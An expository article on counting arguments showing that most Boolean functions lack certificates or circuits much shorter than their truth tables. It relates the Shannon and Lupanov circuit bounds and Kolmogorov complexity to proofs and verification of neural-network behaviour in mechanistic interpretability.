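# Counting arguments that most functions have no certificate shorter than their truth table

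## Truth tables, certificates and proof by enumeration

A counting argument can prove that some objects have no short description, without identifying any of them, by showing that the objects outnumber the short strings available to describe them. Claude Shannon used this reasoning in 1949 to show that almost all functions on n binary inputs need very large circuits, and the founders of algorithmic information theory used it in the 1960s to show that some strings resist compression. It also applies to proofs about functions, because a proof is itself a string. Functions vastly outnumber short strings, so for most functions, nothing much shorter than the truth table, the complete list of outputs, can fully specify the function.

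The counting argument now matters in practice to people who study neural networks. They want to guarantee how a network behaves without running it on every possible input, which is impossible for the class of functions the argument describes. It is much less clear whether trained networks resemble that class.

### A function written out in full

A function that reads n bits and returns a single bit has 2^n possible inputs, because each extra bit doubles the number. The function's truth table lists the output for every input. Two programs with the same truth table compute the same function, even if they use different methods.

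With three input bits, the table has eight rows. Each row's output can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables and therefore 256 functions.

| Input | Majority | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column follows the majority rule, which outputs whichever value occurs at least twice in the input. The right-hand column looks like the result of eight coin flips. Fair flips are equally likely to produce either column, since each of the 256 possible tables has probability 1/256, but someone who knows the majority rule can work out the middle column without the table.

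Having a rule is not much of an advantage at three input bits, where the truth table is only eight bits long. Even the coin flips follow a rule: copy the middle bit, unless all three bits agree, in which case flip it. But that sentence takes far more than eight bits to write down, and so does "output the majority", which takes 152 bits at eight bits a character. Rules become useful as the table grows. The same 19 characters describe majority at nine input bits, where the table has 512 rows, and at 21 input bits, where it has more than two million. If coin flips fill the table for 21 input bits instead, a count of the short strings shows that, except with negligible probability, no page of text will reproduce it, and the two million outputs have to be copied out.

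A neural network also has a truth table. A language model, for example, has finitely many possible inputs, because it reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and can take in only a limited number at once. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives the limit for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as 1,024 tokens; in a longer text, only the last 1,024 count. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) both use this limit to treat text generation as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The states are the finitely many token sequences that fit within the limit.

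GPT-2 has a finite number of possible inputs, but too many to enumerate. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^1,024, or about 10^4,814, full-length inputs. This corresponds to a function on roughly 16,000 input bits. The model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary rather than a single bit, but any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether "the" is the most probable next token, defines a function with an ordinary truth table of 0s and 1s.

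### Certificates, checkers and the brute-force proof

A certificate for a claim about a function is a string that a fixed procedure, the checker, accepts as establishing the claim. The checker is sound if it never accepts a string for a false claim. For example, the string "83 × 97" certifies that 8,051 is not prime, and the checker verifies it by multiplying. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. The checker must also be fixed before anyone chooses the function, because otherwise one could build the answer into the checker and call the empty string a certificate.

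One row of a function's truth table is enough to show that the function outputs 1 somewhere. The obvious way to show that it never outputs 1 is to run it on every possible input and record the results, which is called a brute-force proof.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea precise for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its proofs have two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain computation gives a lower bound on the accuracy of any model of the given type. The second is a trace of that computation on one particular model's weights. The general argument is short and the same for every model, so the trace accounts for nearly all of the proof's length. In the brute-force proof, the computation runs the model on every input and scores the answers, which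 gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. A null proof requires no computation and establishes only that accuracy is at least zero.

The models in that work read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 such inputs. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which a brute-force proof was feasible. With five numbers, the table would have had more than a billion rows.

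A checker that treats a function as a black box, seeing only its outputs, cannot soundly prove a claim about all inputs without checking every row of the truth table. Suppose it accepts the claim "the output is never 1" after seeing every row but one. If the output in the skipped row were changed to 1, the checker would see the same record and accept again, but the claim would be false. By contrast, a real network's outputs all come from the same weights. Nobody can alter one row and leave everything else in place, and a checker that reads the weights may be able to rule out an output of 1 without running the network on that input.

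In practice, people usually run the network on a random sample of inputs. A thousand sampled rows without a 1 are good evidence that 1s are rare, but they don't prove that there are none. The word "certificate" sometimes covers these weaker guarantees. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for a rule for when an experimenter may stop and assert a claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it falsely. They prove that the average number of trials must be at least log(1/α)/D*, where D* is the information each trial gives for telling the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a million multiplies this minimum by about 4.6. If D* is finite, reducing it to zero makes the minimum infinite, so collecting more data of the same sort cannot produce a sound certificate.

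A truth table cannot always settle claims about how a network computes. One example compares two small noisy networks, one recurrent (its units feed back into one another) and one a simple chain, whose outputs have identical probability distributions at the moment they are read. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a quantity from the scientific study of consciousness, and the chain has zero. Someone with the complete input-output record of both networks could not tell which was which.

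An estimate computed from a network's weights is not necessarily a sound certificate. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of successive layers.) Their method tracks an approximate description of the distribution of activity from layer to layer. On networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, it beats sampling over seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, the accompanying theorem bounds the squared error on average over random choices of the weights, so the estimate for one particular network can be wrong without the calculation revealing it. Counting arguments use a stricter standard that requires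 the checker never to be wrong.

### Units of length

Certificate length is measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities. Eight bits, one for each row of the truth table, are therefore enough to identify any of the 256 functions on three inputs.

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it under a fixed decoding procedure, so it depends on the procedure. For example, a decoder for three-bit functions could read a lone 0 as "majority" and a leading 1 as "the eight rows follow". Majority would then take one bit, and each of the other 255 functions would take nine, one more than its plain truth table.

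Kolmogorov complexity removes most of this arbitrariness by allowing any program as a description. It is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed general-purpose language, that produces a given object. Changing the language changes the length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that interprets one language in the other. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program computes them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. An object is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than the object itself.

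Finding a short program that generates an object proves that the object is compressible, but failing to find one proves very little, and no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity. A table that looks random may have a short program that nobody has found. Pseudorandom number generators are designed to produce tables that look random but have short programs.

Programs are one way of describing a function and circuits are another. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that computes output bits from input bits. For three inputs x, y and z, the circuit (x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y)) computes the majority with four gates. Every truth table has some circuit, because one can always build a detector for each row whose output is 1 and join the detectors with ORs. For the coin-flip column above that means four detectors, for 000, 010, 011 and 110. The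 result is just the table again in the form of wiring. (Interpretability researchers also use "circuit" for the part of a neural network that carries out some task, which is a different thing.)

Neural networks can also store truth tables. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) relies on the standard result that a network with one hidden layer can realize any function on a finite domain. The paper's transformer contains such a layer, trained to reproduce the truth table for Boolean expressions with a single operator, and a dictionary lookup could replace it. So the fact that a neural network computes a function is not, by itself, evidence of a rule behind it.

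### What understanding a network could save

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a trained network from its weights and internal activity. Part of its appeal is that it might replace the enumeration of inputs with something much smaller. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this hope in terms of features, the separate properties of an input that a network represents internally. The aim is to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. A complete list of features would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units" of the computation, so one would enumerate parts of the network instead of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presented algorithms that extract part of a vision model and prove that it agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs,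 which testing individual points cannot do.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on mathematical explanations of neural networks, gives a small example of the saving. It describes a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that looks haphazard but always outputs TRUE. We can confirm this by checking all 256 cases, or we can look at the wiring. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half that read the same inputs, and an OR gate combines their outputs. The bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and an AND wherever the top half has an OR. The NOT gates are opposite at the inputs and match in all the later layers. By De Morgan's laws, which turn the negation of "A and B" into "not A or not B", the bottom half computes exactly the negation of the top. One of the two halves is therefore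 always true, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

ARC counts one bit for each condition the explanation depends on: one for the final OR gate, 15 for the pattern of NOTs and seven for the paired ANDs and ORs. The total is 23 bits, compared with 256 for having no explanation. For a circuit built the same way on n inputs, where n is a power of two, the explanation takes 3n − 1 bits. With 16 inputs, that is 47 bits, while brute force requires checking 65,536 cases.

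ARC built that circuit to have a pattern. Trained networks are harder to analyze, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between eight and 1,408 parameters, several of them trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a ten-parameter model that reads two numbers, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network is linear, and examined the regions one at a time. This predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The method is still enumeration, by region instead of by input, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter model, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to limit the number of cases, and reported more or less full understanding. It did not reach that understanding of a 432-parameter model, although it identified some neurons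 that compute running maximums.

That failure could mean two things. The 432-parameter model might have a compact explanation that nobody has found yet, or some of what it does might have no explanation shorter than a list of cases. Random tables are the purest example of the second possibility. A large table of coin flips has no mirror-image halves or other features to discover, and no underlying mechanism that would allow a shorter description. A trained network may well contain parts like this, since many facts, such as telephone numbers, follow from no rule. ARC considers a network that memorizes facts and asks whether a lookup table counts as a valid explanation of it. It does, if no other explanation leaves less surprise overall.

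Counting can show with some precision when enumeration is unavoidable, because that question concerns all functions taken together. It is harder to determine whether a trained network ever requires enumeration, because training does not draw a function at random from the set of all truth tables. A network with a few million weights can realize only a minute fraction of the tables, and training reaches some of those it can realize far more readily than others.

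## Choosing what a certificate must show and how to charge for it

Anyone who wants to prove that a network has no short certificate must first decide what the certificate has to show. It might have to let a checker recover the whole function from the certificate alone, or it might only have to show that a network the checker already has meets a stated specification or has an average score of at least some number. Counting directly limits what can be recovered from a short certificate. In the other two cases, the checker can examine the network itself, and it may need no certificate if nothing restricts how it does so.

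### Recovery, specification and average score

A single function can illustrate all three tasks. It reads 21 bits, and the first is a switch. When the switch is 0, the output is 0. When the switch is 1, the other 20 bits select the output from a table of 2^20 = 1,048,576 coin flips. Suppose a Boolean circuit computes this function, and its last gate is an AND of the switch and the output of a large lookup circuit.

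To recover the function, the checker must be able to compute every output from the certificate, including all the coin flips. The flips can fall in 2^1,048,576 ways, and each way gives a different function. Two of these functions cannot share a certificate, because the checker would rebuild the same table for both. So there must be at least as many certificates as functions, and nearly all the certificates must be about a million bits long. This holds however long the checker runs and whatever algorithm it uses.

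A checker that has the circuit can confirm the specification "the output is 0 whenever the switch is 0" by looking at the last gate. The million coin flips are still incompressible, but the specification does not depend on them.

An average score gives the function one point for each input on which it outputs 0. The last gate is enough to prove that the average is at least 1/2, because the switch is off in half of the inputs. The true average is about 3/4, since about half of the coin flips are also 0. To prove a bound close to 3/4, the checker needs information about the flips. If it looks up rows one at a time, each 0 it finds raises the bound by only one part in 2,097,152.

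Specifications for language models are harder to prove. To interpret a layer of a model, researchers often train a stand-in network that imitates the layer but has units that are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to prove that a stand-in stays within a distance δ of the real layer in every coordinate. The proof has to cover a continuous region of activations, built from versions of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. Their verifier works on a combined network that outputs the difference between the layer and the stand-in. A binary search finds the smallest δ that the verifier can prove, and adversarial attacks, which look for inputs with a large difference, give a lower bound on δ. For one stand-in at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1, which is comparable to how far the synonyms moved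 the model's own activations.

The verifier has the weights of both networks, so the proof does not need to reconstruct the layer. The proof covers only part of the model. Verifiers of this kind cannot yet follow the synonyms through every layer, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate region at each layer from the activations that occur there.

Gross and colleagues, whose models pick the largest of four numbers, prove lower bounds on average scores. A scoring function compares the network's output with the right answer, and each theorem gives a lower bound b on the average score over some distribution of inputs. The score can be any formally defined measure. They use accuracy, with all 16,777,216 inputs equally likely. A bound of 95% would allow up to 838,860 wrong answers without identifying any of them. Only a bound above 1 − 1/16,777,216 would exclude every error, and the theorem would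 then amount to a specification.

### The empty certificate

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn to combine two elements of a finite group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Their verifier is a program that takes the network's weights, the group and a string encoding an interpretation of the network. It returns a number that must never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the string contains. Without that requirement, someone could write a false accuracy into the string.

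Wu and colleagues give two simple examples of verifiers that use an empty string, corresponding to the null proof and the brute-force proof. The brute-force verifier returns the exact accuracy, which is the best possible bound. If we measure a certificate only by the length of its string, this one has size zero. The same method works for any specification over finitely many inputs that a checker can test one input at a time.

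A useful string saves the verifier time. In this work, the verifier uses the string to build an idealized version of the network and computes that version's margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. It then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealized ones. A mistaken interpretation doesn't affect soundness, but it produces an idealized network unlike the real one, so the bound on the difference is large and the guaranteed accuracy is low.

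ARC met the same difficulty when it tried to make a broader idea precise, namely that a circuit with a very surprising property must have some structure that explains it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes a first attempt about circuits that output 1 on every input. It conjectured that some fast checker would accept a suitable short string for every such circuit, but would accept no string for 99% of random circuits. A checker could meet these conditions without using the string, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. If random circuits behaved like random functions, seven inputs would be enough, since the chance of seven 1s in a row is 1 in 128. (Many random circuits are in fact constant, which was a second problem with the attempt.)

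ARC then considered circuits that read 2n bits, return n bits and never return all zeros. A random function returns all zeros on about one input in 2^n, so it almost certainly does so on at least one of its 2^(2n) inputs, but a checker that samples inputs is unlikely to find one. The final version keeps this feature and uses reversible circuits, whose gates never merge two different inputs. It limits the length of the string and the checker's running time to a polynomial in the size of the circuit, which rules out enumeration. The 99% condition is much weaker than soundness. Raising it to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, a question about computational hardness that counting strings cannot answer.

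So to claim that a given network has no short certificate, we must also limit the checker's time or let the checker see only the network's outputs.

### Bits, steps and queries

When a certificate must allow recovery, bits are the natural measure of its length, because counting arguments count strings. Bits can also measure explanations that are not proofs. ARC's surprise accounting adds the bits in an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain given that explanation. For the eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE, an empty explanation leaves 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation. An OR of two random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log2(4/3), or about 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25. But a circuit that ends in an OR can still output FALSE, so this total is not the length of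 any sound certificate.

Even a single explanation's length can be measured in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length and its Kolmogorov complexity, and note that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. Anyone who claims a minimum length therefore has to say which measure they used.

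Counting the checker's steps penalizes enumeration. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) considers one layer of a network, an MLP with d_mlp units that reads and writes vectors of length d_model. Running the layer on n inputs takes on the order of n × d_mlp × d_model operations. The paper aims for d_mlp × d_model + n, which is linear in the number of weights, and calls this the information-theoretic limit because a checker must at least read the weights. But a checker needs to read every weight only if every weight could affect the claim. In the circuit with the switch, the last gate determines whether the circuit meets the specification, so the checker can ignore the rest.

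One can also charge for bits and steps together. *Arthur-Merlin Streaming Complexity* (2013) defines the cost of a proof system as T + W, where T is the verifier's running time and W is the length of the proof. Replacing a long record of every output with an empty certificate and a checker that recomputes them all then doesn't help.

Neither T nor W includes the work of finding the proof, which can be the harder part. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures a proof's compactness by the number of arithmetic operations needed to verify it. But researchers have written such proofs by hand, and the paper identifies the difficulty of writing them as the main obstacle for larger models.

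If the network is hidden, the natural measure is the number of queries, meaning the rows of the truth table that the checker looks up. In complexity theory, a function's certificate complexity is the number of input bits that one must know to determine its value, in the worst case (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026, *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*). This definition applies to a network if we treat its entire truth table as the input and the claim about the network as the function. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* gives the example of the OR of N bits. When the first bit is 1, that bit alone determines the value, but when all the bits are 0, a certificate must include all N.

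If the circuit with the switch is inside a black box, a checker needs 1,048,576 queries to prove that the output is 0 whenever the switch is 0, whereas a checker that can see the wiring needs to inspect only one gate. Giving the black-box checker an accompanying string does not reduce the number of queries, however long the string is, because any row the checker skips could contain a 1. A string can help with other claims, such as the claim that a table contains a 1. If the string gives the position of a 1, the checker needs only one query, but without it the checker may have to search the whole table.

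### Checkers that toss coins

A limit on certificates can disappear if the checker is allowed a small chance of error. In *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, Williams (2016) gives certificates for the exact number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. That number determines whether the circuit ever outputs 1, as well as its average output. Trying every input takes 2^n runs for a circuit with n inputs. For circuits whose depth grows more slowly than n, the certificate has roughly 2^(n/2) bits, and a checker that tosses coins can verify it in roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With 40 inputs, ignoring smaller factors, that is about a million steps instead of a trillion.

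The certificate is a polynomial that encodes, for each setting of half the input bits, how many settings of the other half make the circuit output 1. The checker evaluates the polynomial at one random point and compares the result with a value it computes from the circuit. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so a false certificate almost always fails the test. The checker is not strictly sound, because a false certificate can occasionally pass.

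*Computationally Sound Proofs* relaxes soundness in another way. Its proofs are short, very easy to verify, and carry a "strong computational guarantee", meaning that false statements may have accepted proofs, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. A counting argument concerns which strings exist, so it does not limit certificates of this type.

### Pairing a general argument with a computation

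The two-part template of Gross and colleagues applies to average scores, requires strict soundness and counts the computation needed for checking. They call the general argument Q and the computation on the weights C. For a particular network, C returns the bound b.

The work can shift between Q and C. Q is almost trivial in the brute-force proof, but in a proof that uses less computation it includes a lemma that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, containing at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences related to them. C then needs to check only the simple sequences, which cuts the arithmetic from about 2^47 operations to 2^25 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 99.9% to 95%.

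Because the trace accounts for nearly all of the proof, Gross and colleagues can use a simple measure, given in their slides as "Length of proof = cost of running computation". They report how the amount of computation grows with the size of the model and its input, and they estimate the number of floating-point operations by running their code on dummy arrays, which record only their shapes, and adding up the operations. For singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simpler parts, they count the operations needed to verify the result instead of those needed to find it.

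Gross and colleagues allow any proof system in which the time to check a proof is linear in its length. This excludes the empty certificate, since a checker given an empty proof would have no time to run the network. It also excludes some systems used for computer-checked mathematics, such as Martin-Löf type theory, in which a short proof can require a long computation to check. For those systems, they would measure the trace of the checking instead.

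The template leaves one gap because Q assumes exact real arithmetic, while C runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. A complete proof would bound the rounding error in C by ε and the rounding error in the network's own score by ε′, and would guarantee only b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to supply these bounds but leave this to future work.

### Proving a limit for the wrong task

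The available lower bounds depend on both the task and the charge. This table assumes a checker that never accepts a false claim.

| Task | Charge | Lower bound available |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the whole function | Bits | Counting, however fast the checker |
| Meet a specification, network in hand | Bits only | None if the checker can run every input |
| Meet a specification, network in hand | Bits plus steps | Time to read the weights that matter; much larger bounds need computational hardness |
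| Meet a specification, black box | Queries | Up to every row of the table |
| Reach an average score, network in hand | Bits only | None if the checker can run every input |
| Reach an average score, network in hand | Bits plus steps | Reading time; much larger bounds need computational hardness |
| Reach an average accuracy of b, black box | Queries | At least a fraction b of the rows |

The easiest mistake is to prove a limit for certificates from which the whole function can be recovered, then assert the same limit for certificates that only show the function meets a specification. For example, almost every function on 21 bits has no description much shorter than its table of 2,097,152 rows. It does not follow that proving a network with 21 input bits never produces a forbidden output must take about two million bits.

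The conclusion does not follow from the premises, although they are true. The checker already has the network, so the certificate does not need to describe it. The specification also concerns only one property of the outputs. The circuit with the switch is a counterexample. Recovering its function takes about a million bits for nearly every set of coin flips, but its last gate is enough to prove that the output is 0 whenever the switch is off. A more complicated lookup circuit would not change this, because the AND gate blocks the lookup circuit's output when the switch is off.

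A limit on recovery also applies to certificates if the checker sees only the certificate and the certificate must establish the correct output for every input. One could then write down the entire truth table by checking which output the certificate establishes for each input. Claiming the limit for any weaker specification requires showing how to rebuild the function from a certificate that meets that specification.

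## Counting functions against certificates

When a certificate must establish every output of a function and the checker sees only the certificate, comparing the number of functions with the number of short strings gives a minimum certificate length. There are 2^N functions whose truth tables have N = 2^n rows.

### The pigeonhole bound

There are 2^k strings of k bits, so the number of strings shorter than L bits, including the empty string, is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−1) = 2^L − 1. With three input bits, the truth table is 8 bits long, and there are 256 functions but only 255 strings shorter than the table.

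A sound checker cannot accept the same string as a certificate for two different functions, because their truth tables differ in at least one row. There are 256 Boolean functions on three bits but only 255 binary strings shorter than their eight-bit truth tables, so at least one of these functions has no certificate shorter than its table.

Counting gives a stronger result than one function out of 256 if we ask how many functions have certificates that save a given number of bits. A certificate that saves more than c bits is shorter than N − c bits. Fewer than 2^(N−c) strings are that short, so fewer than 2^(N−c) functions have such a certificate. These functions make up less than 2^(N−c)/2^N = 2^−c of all 2^N functions.

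With eight input bits, N is 256. A certificate that saves more than 20 bits is shorter than 236 bits, and fewer than one function in 2^20 = 1,048,576 has one. Up to about 10^71 functions could still have such a certificate, because there are about 10^77 functions in total.

The bound 2^−c depends on the number of bits saved, c, not on the size of the table. Functions with certificates that save a fixed proportion of the table therefore become rarer very quickly as the table grows.

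| Input bits | Rows | Share of functions that can save more than a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | At most 255/256 |
| 8 | 256 | Less than 1 in 33 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | Less than 2^−6,553 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | Less than 2^−209,715 |

By the same arithmetic, a page of text almost certainly cannot specify a truth table on 21 input bits filled in by coin flips. The table has 2^21 = 2,097,152 bits, while a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000. Fewer than 2^24,001 strings are that long or shorter, so the chance that any of them specifies the table is less than 2^−2,073,151.

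A cleverer checker cannot do much better than a simple one. The best design lists the functions in some order and assigns strings to them, shortest first. Even then, certificates are on average less than two bits shorter than truth tables. For functions of three input bits, they average 1.96 bits shorter than the eight-bit truth table.

Allowing more than two possible outputs changes the number of functions but not the number of certificates. With D inputs and M possible outputs there are M^D functions, and writing one out takes D × log2 M bits. The share of functions with a certificate more than c bits shorter than this total, rounded down to a whole number, is again less than 2^−c. For the largest-of-four networks of Gross and colleagues, D is 16,777,216, M is 64, and each row takes six bits, so nearly every such function needs a certificate of about 100 million bits. The maximum is an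 exception because one line of text describes it.

We can also count within a smaller family of functions, starting from the logarithm of the family's size. Jukna's textbook *Boolean Function Complexity* (2012) gives the example of symmetric functions, such as majority, whose output depends only on how many input bits are 1. There are n + 1 possible numbers of 1s, so there are 2^(n+1) symmetric functions, and n + 1 bits are enough to specify any of them. With 21 input bits, a symmetric function needs only 22 bits, while functions in general need about two million. The networks of a given size are also a small family, so the general bound does not apply to them directly.

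### Checkers that nobody has invented yet

The only fact the derivation uses about the checker is that no string certifies two functions. The checker's speed, its axioms and the language of its certificates don't matter, and it could even rely on mathematics that nobody has discovered. Any fixed checker of this kind amounts to a rule that assigns at most one table to each string, and the count covers every such rule, including rules that no computer could carry out.

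We must fix the checker before choosing the function, because a checker with the function's truth table stored inside it could accept a single bit as the certificate.

To cover many checkers at once, we have to count the checkers too. Fewer than 2^(d+1) programs are at most d bits long. Under each one, a share of less than 2^−c of the functions have certificates more than c bits shorter than their truth tables, so the share that have such a certificate under at least one of them is less than 2^(d+1−c). For example, a function of 21 input bits has a truth table of 2,097,152 bits. If we allow every sound checker whose program fits in a million bits (125 kilobytes) and set c to 1,000,021, the share is less than 2^−20. So fewer than one function in a million has a certificate shorter than 1,097,131 bits under any of these checkers.

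### Shannon's count of circuits

Circuits also specify functions, and we can count them in the same way. John Riordan and Claude Shannon did this for formulas in 1942. In 1949 Shannon did it for networks of relay contacts, the switches in telephone exchanges, and showed that almost all functions of n inputs need about 2^n/n contacts. People had earlier thought that n² might always be enough, because the most contacts needed for one, two, three and four inputs were 1, 4, 8 and 14. For 64 inputs, 2^n/n is 2^58, while n² is only 4,096.

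Jukna gives the argument for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each. We can describe a circuit with s gates by listing each gate's type and the sources of its inputs, which can be other gates, the n input bits or their negations. There are at most 2(s + 2n)² choices for each gate, so there are at most 2^s × (s + 2n)^(2s) descriptions.

That total counts every function many times over, because the numbering of the gates is arbitrary. Renumbering them gives s! different descriptions of circuits that compute the same function. Dividing by s!, which is at least (s/3)^s, leaves at most 6^s × s^s × e^(4n) functions. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about

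s × log2 s + 2.6s + 5.8n.

Now set s = 2^n/n. The first term becomes 2^n − (2^n/n) × log2 n. For large n, the subtracted term is larger than the other two terms combined, so circuits with 2^n/n gates compute only a vanishing share of the 2^(2^n) functions.

With 16 input bits, 2^n/n is 4,096 gates. The formula gives at most 2^59,833 functions with circuits of that size, out of 2^65,536, so the share is less than 2^−5,700. Without the division by s!, the formula would give about 2^102,492 descriptions, which is more than the number of functions, so it would not show that any function needs a larger circuit. This cruder count still gives a lower bound on circuit size, but the bound approaches half of Shannon's as n grows.

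### Why 2^n/n gates are still about 2^n bits

A circuit of 4,096 gates takes nearly as many bits to describe as the 65,536-row truth table of a 16-bit function, because each gate takes several bits to specify. In a circuit of s gates, each of a gate's two inputs takes about log2 s bits to identify. Renumbering the gates doesn't change what the circuit computes, which saves about log2 s bits per gate and leaves roughly log2 s. For a circuit of 2^n/n gates, that is a little less than n. In the 16-bit example, the total is 59,833 bits, or 14.6 bits per gate. In general, 2^n/n gates at about n bits each take about 2^n bits, the length of the truth table.

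Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2023) use an exact version of this conversion in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*. A circuit with 2^n/n gates can be encoded in 2^n − 1 bits, one bit shorter than the truth table. There are half as many such encodings as truth tables, so at least half of all functions have no circuit of that size.

The conversion from gates to bits can also be checked on formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place, so nothing can be reused. Riordan and Shannon found that most functions of n bits need formulas with about 2^n/log2 n inputs at the bottom, counting repetitions. For n = 16 that is 16,384, four times the number of gates in the circuit bound. But identifying the variable at each of those inputs takes only about log2 n bits, so the total is again about 2^n bits. The gate counts differ because a gate in a circuit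 carries more information than one in a formula. A circuit with a sixteenth as many gates as the truth table has rows therefore compresses the function only if its description in bits is also shorter than the table.

### Lupanov's matching construction

The count does not show whether some functions need far more than 2^n/n gates. The obvious circuit, with a detector for each truth-table row whose output is 1, can take about n × 2^n gates, which is n² times 2^n/n. Muller showed in 1956 that a constant multiple of 2^n/n is always enough. In 1958 Oleg Lupanov reduced the constant to 1, apart from a correction that shrinks as n grows.

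Lupanov's method computes common pieces of the truth table once and reuses them. *On a Modification of Lupanov's Method with More Uniform Distribution of Fan-out*, by Lozhkin and Shiganov, describes how to choose the pieces.

Splitting the input into groups of 12 and 52 bits turns the truth table into a grid with 2^12 = 4,096 rows and 2^52 columns. The grid is then cut horizontally into 90 bands of at most 46 rows each. Within a band, each column contains one of at most 2^46 patterns of 0s and 1s. The circuit first computes every possible pattern for every band. This takes about one gate per pattern, because each pattern is the OR of a pattern with one fewer 1 and a detector for a single row. Each column is then the OR of 90 of these patterns, one per band, which takes 89 more gates. Finally, a selector uses the 52-bit group to select the right column.

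Computing the patterns takes about 1.4 × 2^52 gates, assembling the columns takes 89 × 2^52, and the selector takes at most 4 × 2^52. The total is about 94 × 2^52 gates, compared with Shannon's lower bound of 2^58, or 64 × 2^52. So the hardest function on 64 bits needs at most about one and a half times as many gates as the lower bound.

Nearly all of the gates are in the middle step, where each one adds as many as 46 entries to a column. In the general construction, the bands are about n − 3 log2 n lines high. If they were much higher, there would be too many patterns to compute in advance. As n grows, the ratio of the height to n approaches 1, so each gate supplies close to n bits of the table. The lower bound allows about n bits per gate on average, so little further improvement is possible.

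In the best bounds that Lozhkin and Shiganov report, almost every function needs at least (2^n/n) × (1 + (log2 n − O(1))/n) gates, where O(1) stands for some constant, and no function needs more than (2^n/n) × (1 + (log2 n + log2 log2 n + O(1))/n). These bounds are very close, so the hardest function needs only slightly more gates than a typical one.

Constructions can also expose mistakes in a count. An earlier paper had claimed a higher lower bound, with 2 × log2 n in place of log2 n. It relied on a new estimate of the number of circuits with a given number of branching gates, meaning gates whose output goes to more than one place. But Lozhkin had already shown how to build every function with fewer gates than the claimed minimum for large n. Lozhkin and Shiganov also built near-optimal circuits for almost all functions with at least about one gate in 32 branching, which the estimate implied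 was impossible. The estimate had missed some circuits. This is worse than counting some twice, because it makes a lower bound look stronger than it is, while double counting only weakens the bound.

Jukna also combines the two bounds to prove that for any size t between n and 2^(n−2)/n, some function has a circuit with 4t gates but none with t. The proof uses functions that depend on at most m of their input bits, with m chosen so that Shannon's bound for m bits is just above t. Lupanov's construction then gives the function a circuit with at most 4t gates.

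The upper bound carries over to neural networks. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, convert a circuit into a network by replacing each gate with a small network that computes the same function, so the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of gates. Every function on n bits can therefore be computed by a network with some constant multiple of 2^n/n neurons.

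### The complexity of an individual table

The counts so far cover all functions together, and the length of a single table's certificate depends on the checker. Kolmogorov complexity, which Andrei Kolmogorov defined in 1965, assigns each table its own number, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The same pigeonhole bound applies, so less than a 2^−c fraction of tables with N rows have complexity below N − c. No table has complexity much above N, because a program can contain the table and print it.

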